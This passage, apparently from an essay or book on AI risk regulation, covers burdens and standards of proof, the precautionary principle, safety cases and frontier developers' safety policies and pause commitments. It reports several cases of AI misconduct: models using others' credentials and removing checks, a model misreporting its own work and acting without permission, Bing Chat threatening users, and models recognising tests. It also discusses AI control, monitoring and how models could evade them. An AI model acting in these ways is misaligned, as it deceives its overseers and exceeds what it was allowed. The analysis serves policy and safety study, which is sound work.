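Suppose a regulator won't accept a risk above 0.1 per cent, and any safety argument for a powerful model still has at least a 10 per cent chance of being flawed. The developer must then show, with separate evidence, that the risk would be under 1 per cent even if its argument failed. If no such evidence exists, the standard amounts to a ban. If the regulator instead relaxes the standard until existing tests can meet it, the public bears any risk those tests are too crude to rule out.

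Some people would accept the ban, but they should be able to describe evidence that would change their minds. Danaher's objection applies to a standard that no possible evidence could meet, not to one that is out of reach today.

Others say that demanding this much certainty would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no known way for a dropped pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two tiny risks cancel out. By contrast, people have described several ways a powerful AI system could cause a catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to the related worry that huge stakes let any tiny probability dictate what we do, arguing that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. It also compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers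 warned against the launch without large statistical trials to support them. Since doing nothing is also a choice, people have to decide using rough probabilities.

A developer can also try to make its argument less likely to fail. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, finding separate arguments for the same conclusion, and having a team of devil's advocates challenge the team that made the assessment. They also suggest checking a risk estimate against smaller, more common accidents. For example, OpenAI's automated auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and removing checks that got in their way. If a safety argument implied that this behaviour should occur once in a million tasks, but it appeared in the logs once in a thousand, the developer would have found a flaw in the argument without waiting for a catastrophe. Anthropic says it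 will keep several parallel lines of argument, which helps to the extent that they don't all depend on the model being unable to recognise a test.

The developer can also reduce the harm a flaw would do. In the example with a total risk of 0.51 per cent, almost all of the risk came from a 10 per cent chance of a flaw and a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe if there was one. Suppose the company gives the model only to a few hundred supervised users, without internet access, and this cuts the 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The total falls to about 0.06 per cent, which is below the threshold, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. But the company also gives up most of the gain from a wide release, which lowers its threshold, so it may have to restrict the model further. The precaution also works only if the restrictions hold, and a model that can escape them is one of the dangers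 the argument was supposed to rule out.

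## Who must supply the evidence and who sets the standard

Developers and regulators could agree on how unlikely a catastrophe must be and how much testing is needed to estimate its likelihood, but still disagree about who must do the testing and what happens if nobody does. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be, the *burden of proof* is who must supply it, and the *default* is what happens if that party doesn't. People tend to treat the burden and the default as one question because a law that assigns the burden usually fixes the default as well.

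In court, who must prove a claim is a separate question from how strong the proof must be. In an English or American criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, the person suing has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. The accuser bears the burden in both and loses if the evidence falls short, but the standard is much higher when someone may go to prison. The burden can also shift within a single trial. In England, a defendant who pleads insanity has to prove it, though only to the civil standard.

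The high criminal standard fits the threshold formula. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury that wants to minimise expected harm should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

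American law has assigned the burden of proof in opposite ways for medicines and industrial chemicals. A company can't sell a new drug until its evidence satisfies the Food and Drug Administration. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, however, the Environmental Protection Agency could restrict a chemical only by proving that it posed an "unreasonable risk". In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, the law professor Noah Sachs (2011) counted more than 35 uses of that phrase in the act and found that the agency bore the burden in every one. He blamed this for the lack of basic toxicity data on most of the chemicals in cookware, toys and beauty products. Congress strengthened the act in 2016.

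The default matters most when a regulator is short of time. Suppose an agency has 90 days to examine each new AI model but only enough staff to examine half of them. If companies may release any model that the agency hasn't objected to, half the models go out unexamined. If companies have to wait for approval, half the models stay unreleased, including many safe ones.

### When the burden decides the outcome

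Suppose everyone agrees that a new model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and the law requires 95 per cent confidence from whoever bears the burden of proof. If the regulator has to show that the model is dangerous, the company can release it, because 20 per cent is well below 95. If the company has to show that the model is safe, it can't release it, because it can be only 80 per cent confident. The burden of proof decides the outcome whenever the probability of danger is between 5 and 95 per cent. If the standard were "more likely than not", the burden would matter only when the probability was exactly 50 per cent.

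Evidence usually moves people out of that middle range eventually. After millions of people have taken a drug for 20 years, most observers will agree on whether it is dangerous, and it no longer matters much who had the burden of proof. A new technology has no such record, so who bears the burden can determine whether people use it at all.

Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much evidence anyone collects. A chemical company under the 1976 act had little reason to test its products for toxicity, because it could sell them without testing and a bad result would only help the agency. A drug company has to test a drug before selling it, but it has a reason to run trials that make the drug look good. Moving the burden to a company therefore produces more evidence without making the evidence impartial.

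### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties deal with this kind of uncertainty through the *precautionary principle*, which has a weak and a strong form. Under the weak form, a lack of decisive evidence of harm is no reason to refuse to regulate. Governments adopted a version of the weak form at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 for threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the weak form sensible. It removes an excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't settle what a government should do or who should do the research.

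The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity that may cause harm. A group of scientists, officials and activists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 took this position. Under Sachs's definition, governments should presume in favour of regulating anything that poses a serious threat to health or the environment, even if scientists don't fully understand the threat, and whoever wants to go ahead has to overcome that presumption.

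Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. Suppose a government wants to stop the release of a model that might help terrorists make a pathogen. The same model might help researchers find a cure for a common cancer, so stopping it also threatens people's health. Under the strong form, the government would have to prove that stopping the release was safe, which it couldn't do, so the principle would forbid both releasing the model and stopping its release. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they dislike losses more than missed gains, trust nature too much, and focus on dangers that come easily to mind.

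Sachs replies that the principle requires companies to study and justify the risks they create, as drug companies already do, but doesn't ban anything. A law could let a company meet this burden by showing that the benefits outweigh the costs. He doesn't want the principle applied to every risk, but thinks it suits cases where people are very unsure how bad a harm would be or how often it would happen, or where the harm would fall unfairly.

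I think Sunstein is right that the precautionary principle can't determine which activity must be justified. Somebody has to choose, for reasons from outside the principle. There are good reasons to require justification for releasing a powerful general model, and they don't apply to a spelling checker. A missed danger might be far worse than a false alarm, it might be permanent, and the developer can test the model more cheaply than anyone else.

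### Evidence first

Many people in AI policy would put the burden on those who want restrictions. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful models, saying that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers published a call for evidence-based AI policy. They argued that the evidence for a risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Bad rules can become entrenched, and a government that acts on a mistaken theory of the danger may stop useful work without making anyone safer.

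Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that this approach can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have legal reasons not to write things down. The paper quotes a guide for lawyers' clients warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may hurt the company "when a lawsuit arises". Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and others have never happened, though that doesn't rule them out. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

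They also recall how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. They print three unlabelled quotations, from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a physicist arguing against climate action in 1990, and members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but the comparison proves less than it seems to, because the US Surgeon General had already concluded by 1965 that smoking causes lung cancer. The doctor was denying good evidence, while someone who says today that there is little direct evidence of AI causing mass casualties is telling the truth. The tobacco case is a better guide to how companies act when they benefit from doubt.

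Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do, such as releasing a certain kind of model. *Process* rules govern how developers work, for instance by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, report incidents and let outsiders check their work. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Of the 15 process measures they list, they judged in February 2025 that the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one, though there has been more legislation since.

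Developers might object that paperwork costs money and that the information may lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if the information persuades lawmakers to go further, the policy is working as it should. This seems right for large developers, but a small company would find it much harder to produce 15 kinds of documentation, which is a reason to exempt it.

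The two camps agree more than they seem to. In July 2025, Bommasani's group published a fuller version, which also cited tobacco and fossil fuels as cases where companies had used calls for evidence to justify inaction. It recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms afterwards and protect independent researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, counts simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies as evidence, along with observed harms.

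Process rules such as reporting requirements leave open how strong the evidence must be before a government may stop a release. A "high evidentiary standard" for restrictions makes sense if false alarms are the worse error. But it would let through a model with a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, even if that danger could kill millions. Reporting doesn't remove this problem, because it can't produce direct evidence of a catastrophe before the first one happens.

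Casper and colleagues also complain that the 2024 article didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies, including Meta. The 2025 version listed its authors' company ties. Readers may reasonably check an argument more carefully if its authors would gain from people accepting it, though a conflict of interest doesn't refute the argument.

### Shared standards

If Rudner and Douglas are right about inductive risk, a company that profits from a product can defend almost any study by saying that it weighs false alarms and missed dangers differently. Miguel Ohnesorge (2020), in *The Limits of Conventional Justification*, describes the case of bisphenol A, a plastics chemical that can harm the body because it resembles the hormone oestrogen. Many government-funded studies found that it caused cancer. Industry-funded studies kept finding it harmless, but they used a strain of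 rat already known to be insensitive to oestrogen. A manufacturer could defend that choice of rat by saying that plastics are so useful that it wants to avoid false alarms.

The philosopher Torsten Wilholt has tried to explain what is wrong with that defence. In *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness* (2015), he argues that methods have no single degree of reliability, so it is not enough to say that the insensitive rats were an unreliable method. He imagines testing all 80 million people in Germany for HIV, which about 40,000 of them carry. A good rapid test would find practically all the carriers and give about 240,000 healthy people a false positive, so it would be right 99.7 per cent of the time. A fake test that always came out negative would be useless, yet it would be right 99.95 per cent of the time, because it would be wrong only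 about the 40,000 carriers.

Wilholt concludes that a method should be judged on how reliable its positive results are, how reliable its negative results are, and how often it gives a result for a given effort. Improving one usually makes another worse, and the right balance depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Researchers disagree about how bad each error is, and they can't easily guess each other's values, so a research community settles on common standards, such as the 5 per cent significance level. These are partly conventions, like driving on the left. Several balances would do, but researchers have to use the same one to rely on each other's results. Ohnesorge quotes Wilholt's definition of industry bias as breaking such a convention to make a preferred result more likely, and the bisphenol A studies fit this definition.

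A shared standard would help with AI too. If one developer has its model attempt each dangerous task a hundred times and another allows only one attempt, "our model failed the test" means different things. If both had to allow a hundred attempts and use the same pass mark, a hospital or a government could compare the two models, even if it would have chosen a different mark.

But Wilholt's account helps only where there is already a convention to break. Tests for dangerous abilities are new, so a developer that makes one attempt per task and counts doubtful runs as failures may not be breaking any rule. Ohnesorge adds that a convention can itself serve an industry's interests. If the leading developers all agreed to one attempt per task, they would all miss the same dangers even while following the standard. He would accept a convention only provisionally, until researchers can check how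 well it works. AI testers could do this by planting a known ability in a model and seeing whether the standard test detects it.

Conventions also can't cover every choice. In *Epistemic Trust in Science* (2013), Wilholt argues that trusting a researcher ideally means relying on her to have the right attitude to the consequences of her work. That attitude is hard to rely on when her share options depend on the release date.

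### Technologists and the public

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the analysis of technological risk, thought that in a democracy experts should say how large a risk is and society should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, use Starr's distinction to criticise the AI industry. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, and write mainly about military uses of AI and other systems whose failure could kill people. They argue that because no legislature or international body has agreed how much AI risk is tolerable, AI companies and safety organisations have taken over the decision. In their view, these groups justify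 looser limits by appealing to an arms race with China and to speculative dangers of extinction, and the people who profit from the systems in effect decide how many deaths are acceptable.

Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about who decides is hard to answer. A company that picks its own threshold is in the position of Clifford's shipowner, even if the threshold happens to be a good one. Their explanation of why the limits are loose is less convincing. By the threshold formula, someone who believes that AI might cause human extinction should want a very strict limit. The belief loosens the limit only if the person also thinks that letting a rival build the system first would be about as bad, as some companies do. Khlaaf and Myers West doubt that companies are in that kind of race. Governments had also left the question of limits open before companies took it up.

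Even the choice of what to measure involves values. Starr distinguished the risk to each individual from the risk to society. Suppose a technology has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of killing everyone on earth at once. Each person's yearly risk would be a tenth of Starr's limit for nuclear power, but the expected number of deaths would be about 80,000 a year. A company that reported only the individual risk could truthfully say it met the standards of the nuclear industry.

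Voters may misjudge risks in all the ways Sunstein describes, so asking them for the probability of a catastrophe would be a poor idea. They are better placed to say how bad each error would be. In the earlier example of 20 tasks, a panel of citizens could say how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed danger. The testers would set the pass mark at 8 if the panel answered 20, and at 12 if it answered one. The citizens wouldn't need to know how the model works, but somebody would have to explain to them how a false alarm would affect patients waiting for a cure.

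A majority can vote to accept a risk without the consent of everyone exposed to it. Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky surgery, but a patient can refuse an operation. The emigrants in Clifford's story at least chose to board the ship, though nobody told them about its condition. People killed in a pandemic started with a model's help would have had no such choice.

Requiring everyone's consent would not work either, because a single refusal could stop any new technology. Delay also affects people who haven't consented to it, such as those waiting for treatments for incurable diseases, although most people think that exposing someone to a new danger needs more justification than failing to help them. Elected governments can consent on people's behalf, but only for their own citizens. The US Congress represents about 4 per cent of the people an American model could harm in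 a worldwide catastrophe, and none of those who haven't been born. An international agreement would represent more people, though governments that don't answer to their own citizens would also have a say.

### What developers know

Developers can fairly reply that they understand their models better than any outsider. They know how they trained a model, how it did in unpublished tests, and how to get the best performance out of it. An outside panel might require tests that are no longer informative, or miss an ability that the company's own staff would have found quickly.

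Developers' knowledge of how their models work is a good reason to make them supply the evidence. It isn't a reason to let them set the standard, because that knowledge doesn't determine how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing a real danger. Similarly, a surgeon knows the odds of an operation better than the patient does, but the patient decides whether to have it.

A problem with making developers supply the evidence is that regulators then depend on them for information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments to American agencies, describes how regulated companies can gain control of a decision by submitting large amounts of complex material. A regulator with three specialists can't check a 2,000-page submission in a month, so it needs additional reviewers.

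Those reviewers would need most of what the developer has, starting with time and access. A reviewer who has time for only ten break-in attempts can easily miss an ability that the company saw in a hundred. Reviewers would also need a version of the model without its safeguards, because refusals can hide what it can do. They would need the records of all the company's tests, including those it abandoned. Casper and colleagues would have companies give regulators uncensored documents and publish versions with the sensitive parts removed, which would limit the danger of giving away instructions for misuse.

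Outside researchers also need legal protection. They often have to break a model's safeguards to measure how easily criminals could misuse it, but many companies' terms of service forbid this. A company can ban or sue researchers who do it. Casper and colleagues want developers to state whether they promise not to punish such work, and want the law to protect employees who report violations.

Reviewers' independence also depends on who chooses and pays them. The paper industry asked for the 1990 recount of the dioxin tumours and stood to gain from a lower count. A regulator could instead charge every large developer a fee, choose the reviewers itself, and let them publish unfavourable findings without the developer's approval. It would also need the power to delay a release until the review was finished, because otherwise a developer that expected unfavourable findings could release the model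 first.

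## Ruling out danger and making a safety case

Rules about dangerous technology differ in what the evidence has to show and who has to supply it. Some let a developer go ahead until somebody shows that its system is dangerous. Others require the developer to show that the system lacks a particular dangerous ability, or that the system as a whole is safe enough. Companies and governments apply all of these standards to AI, sometimes to the same model.

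### Three standards of evidence

The most permissive standard is to act only once someone has shown that a product is dangerous. A regulator, an outside researcher or an injured customer has to find the evidence, and if nobody does, people go on using the product. The American chemicals law of 1976 worked like this.

A *rule-out standard* requires a developer to test its model for a dangerous capability and apply safeguards unless the tests show that the capability is absent. If the results are inconclusive, the developer must apply the safeguards, but it can usually still release the model with them in place.

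Under the strictest standard, a developer may build or release a system only after showing that the system, with its safeguards, is acceptably safe.

Suppose that after testing, there is still a 20 per cent chance that a model could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. If the law restricts only models proven dangerous, the developer can release the model as it is. A rule-out standard would require the developer to block requests about chemical weapons and protect the weights better against theft. The strictest standard would also require the developer to show that these measures worked well enough.

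An expected-value calculation shows why releasing the model with safeguards can be reasonable. Let G be the gain from release, and suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the model has the ability, in which case release would do harm worth 10G. Releasing it without safeguards is worth G − 0.2 × 10G = −G, and holding it back is worth 0. If safeguards would prevent 90 per cent of the harm but lose 2 per cent of the gain by sometimes refusing legitimate chemists, releasing the model with them is worth 0.98G − 0.2 × G = 0.78G, the best of the three options. These safeguards would be worth adding even if the chance of the ability were only about 0.2 per cent. Without safeguards, holding the model back would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 10 per cent.

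People can therefore reasonably add safeguards on much weaker evidence than they would need to stop a release. But somebody still has to find out whether the safeguards work, because if they prevented only 40 per cent of the harm, releasing the model with them would be worth 0.98G − 0.2 × 6G = −0.22G, and the developer should hold it back.

### When a developer can't rule out a danger

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that matches safeguards to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which rise with a model's dangerous abilities. A model needs ASL-3 safeguards if, for example, it can give people with only basic technical training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

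In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, had this ability. In one of its tests, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic said that it could no longer clearly rule out the ability, as it had for every earlier model, but it did not say that Opus 4 had it. It released the model with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

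Some of these safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI models that monitor conversations as they happen and block help with such weapons. Others protected the weights, for instance by limiting how fast data could leave the servers that held them. At a million bytes a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a file of a trillion bytes, which would give staff time to notice. Anthropic said it might relax the safeguards if further tests showed they weren't needed.

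This precaution let Anthropic release the model without settling a hard question about biology. It had already prepared the safeguards, and few customers would miss the blocked answers. The same policy would be much harder to follow at a level without working safeguards, because a company that couldn't rule out the danger would have to stop. Anthropic still had to rule out ASL-4 for Opus 4, and said it had. A company that would otherwise have to stop has a strong reason to find the evidence good enough.

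OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, and needs safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

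On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" this level for its unreleased model Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, after restricting its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

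In both cases, uncertainty was enough to bring in safeguards, and the requirements were stricter when the possible harm was more severe, but uncertainty didn't stop the release. In less than four weeks, OpenAI went from being unsure whether Astra was dangerous to finding that it was and releasing it. The decision therefore depended on whether the restrictions on Astra were good enough, which OpenAI judged itself.

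Most companies' policies leave such judgments inside the company. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of early policies, found that every policy set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards were insufficient, and that every company intended to explore oversight by outsiders or boards. By 2025, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Google DeepMind was using internal councils to approve its responses, while OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reported to the company's leaders and a board committee. Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission.

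Companies sometimes act on what they find. OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, quotes an interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was less honest than Astra about what it had done. It also pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools when this might be unsafe. Mowshowitz praised the decision. But staff had seen the misbehaviour in tests, so they didn't have to decide what to do about a danger they merely couldn't rule out.

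### How a safety case is built

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades. Britain began requiring them of offshore oil operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk.

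A safety case starts with a claim that is specific enough to be wrong. For a model that might help criminals break into power companies, the claim could be "Offering the model to paying customers through our website will cause fewer than one extra successful attack every ten years." The developer then divides this into three smaller claims: customers won't get much help with such attacks, thieves won't get the weights, and the model won't carry out attacks on its own.

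Each smaller claim needs an argument supported by evidence. Suppose the developer expects 10,000 requests a year for help with attacking a power company. Its tests suggest that classifiers block 98 per cent of them, and that 1 per cent of the remaining 200 would lead to a successful attack. That makes two attacks a year, 20 times the limit. The developer could improve the classifiers until they blocked 99.9 per cent, which would leave ten requests and 0.1 attacks a year, exactly at the limit. Or it could close the accounts of people who keep trying, to reduce the number of requests. Laying out the argument this way shows the developer where it has to improve.

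A good safety case also lists how each step could fail. The 99.9 per cent figure might come from testers less skilled than real criminals, so the developer could pay outside specialists for each way they found around the classifiers. If the developer later gave the model new tools, the 1 per cent figure would no longer hold, and someone would have to review the case before customers got the tools.

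Developers can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm, because safeguards would stop it, or because its aims are good. They can rely on the first argument for weak models, but have to rely more on the others as models become more capable. The argument from good aims is the hardest to support, since a capable model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

A safety case can be elaborate and still be worthless. In 2006 a British air force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its makers had drawn up a safety case over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the case was full of errors, and that the people responsible had treated it largely as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had been flying for more than 30 years was safe anyway. Clifford's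 shipowner similarly trusted his ship because it had survived many earlier voyages.

Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for frontier AI need rethinking from their foundations. The history of the method partly supports this criticism. Engineers who build an oil platform usually begin the case during the design, list the hazards, and change the design to remove them. An AI developer that trains a model first and then assembles test results to justify releasing it produces the same kind of document but skips much of the work that made it useful. The developer will also find it harder to conclude that the model is not safe to release, because by then it has paid for the model.

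A developer may not be able to complete a safety case for a far more capable system before training it, because no one can test a model before it exists and results from smaller models may not carry over. The developer could instead argue that the training itself is safe whatever the model turns out to be able to do, because the computers have no connection to the outside world. But the strength of the barrier needed depends on the model's abilities. A sensible case for beginning a run would therefore cover the run only up to a stated level of ability, where the developer would have to stop and make a new case.

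Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues against waiting for rigorous methods, because they could easily take decades to mature. He compares companies' early commitments, of the form "if a model can do this, we will take these precautions", to the first version of a product, which a company can try, find faults in and improve. He would like critics to focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their policies and whether they ever settle the questions they leave open.

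This is good advice for improving a policy, and it lets companies start using safeguards years earlier. Its weakness is that companies learn from a first version partly by seeing it fail. Such a failure is tolerable when a filter wrongly refuses a chemistry student, but a commitment meant to prevent a permanent loss of control has to work the first time it matters.

### Safety cases for training

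OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. They call full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that it can make these cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings its own complications.

The documents have to cover training the model to behave well, containing it, and monitoring what it does. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of these measures. Developers should find and fix exercises that reward cheating, and set a limit on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before they stop the run. Automatic graders should not see the model's written reasoning, since a model graded on its reasoning may learn to write whatever earns high marks. The company should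 keep records of what agents did in a form that nobody, including the agents, can alter.

Under the OpenAI rules that 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, another member of the team must write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case and estimates the risk separately. The team running the training must answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a flaw that may undermine the case, such as a new security hole, the company must be ready to pause every run it affects.

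When several people can each veto a run, one doubter is enough to stop it. Suppose a run is dangerous and each of three reviewers has a 50 per cent chance of noticing. If their judgments are independent, there is an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one will veto it, compared with a 50 per cent chance that a majority vote would stop it. But these reviewers work for the same company, often hold its shares and read the same documents, so they may all overlook the same thing. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to pre-training or to the use of a finished model.

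OpenAI has since partly filled the gap. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the internet breach in September, and that a new control system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

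According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has given four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to models and internal records. Apollo will examine whether a model could secretly work against its developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR will study the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. The outside groups can report a weak safety case, but OpenAI still decides whether to proceed.

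Mowshowitz was unsure whether OpenAI's guidelines would be enough, but thought that carrying them out in full would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice. Altman had gone further in principle when he told the United Nations Security Council in September that developers should not train a system unless they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. This is a demanding standard, but neither Altman nor the guidelines gave anyone outside OpenAI the authority to find that the company had not met it.

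### Promises to pause

A company can also promise in advance to stop if its safeguards fall behind. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It removed that promise in February 2026. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

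The argument for the change is that a pause by one company may reduce the risk very little if a less careful rival goes ahead. But under the new policy, how strong the evidence must be for a company to carry on depends on how close its rivals are. A company that considers its safety case too weak should wait if it is six months ahead, but if a rival catches up the next day, it may proceed with the same case. The model would be just as dangerous, and competition would tend to be closest when the most capable models were appearing.

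Under a conditional promise, the company has to assess its lead over rivals as well as its safeguards. Rivals keep their unreleased models secret, so the company can only guess how far ahead it is.

### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal within hours. Both proposals would require stronger safeguards as models become more capable.

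Amodei still thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he thinks the industry must slow down enough to proceed safely. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles he wants in law. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they begin training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Government bodies or approved third parties would test and audit models, and independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees. A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the authorities could extend the wait. The authorities could also stop a company from training or deploying a model that reached a certain level of ability without the matching safeguards.

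The waiting period addresses *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human involvement. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, said that Claude led almost none of the work of building a new model at the start of 2026, and 26 per cent by August. He thought models might be able to train the next generation without human oversight as early as 2027, which seemed "extremely dangerous", according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026).

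Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day wait is a shorter version of this. During the wait, the company may still use a new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow longer. Two weeks is enough for tests that thousands of copies can run at once, but it is much less useful for finding rare failures or studying how a model behaves over months of work.

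Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days after each generation of Claude so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He optimistically assumes that six more generations would follow once self-improvement took off, so the waits would add 84 days in total. Under Amodei's proposed law, they would add 360 to 540 days, which would be much more useful, but only if every serious competitor had to wait too.

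Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Small-scale research continues. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It says it will delay pre-training again if the improvements aren't good enough by January.

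If Anthropic's lead is as small as Amodei suggests, this is more than the February policy required. The company also went ahead without waiting for its rivals to agree. But Anthropic itself will decide in January whether its work is sufficient. The sceptical newsletter article *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. It also says that the company's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in October. The delay still took place, but if the article is right, investors learned of it before the public heard it described as an act of leadership.

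Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out he was wrong, and wants him to make a much better safety case. The complaint is fair, because under Amodei's promise Anthropic would keep going while the evidence was unclear, whereas a regulator using the strictest standard would make it wait.

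Mowshowitz supports the five principles but doubts that they would have much effect, because a company could write a risk report that satisfied the rules but revealed little. He notes that Anthropic already wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept its own policy alongside it. He also thinks that companies have not fully delivered the promised employee-like access for evaluators, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Amodei would answer some of this by saying that authorities could halt a company that failed the standard, but the law would have to define failure.

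OpenAI also proposes evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its models passed each threshold of ability. Altman and Brockman warn that people might be unable to control a system they couldn't understand, even if it shared their aims. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future. For the first threshold, they want developers to show that they can still monitor what a model is doing.

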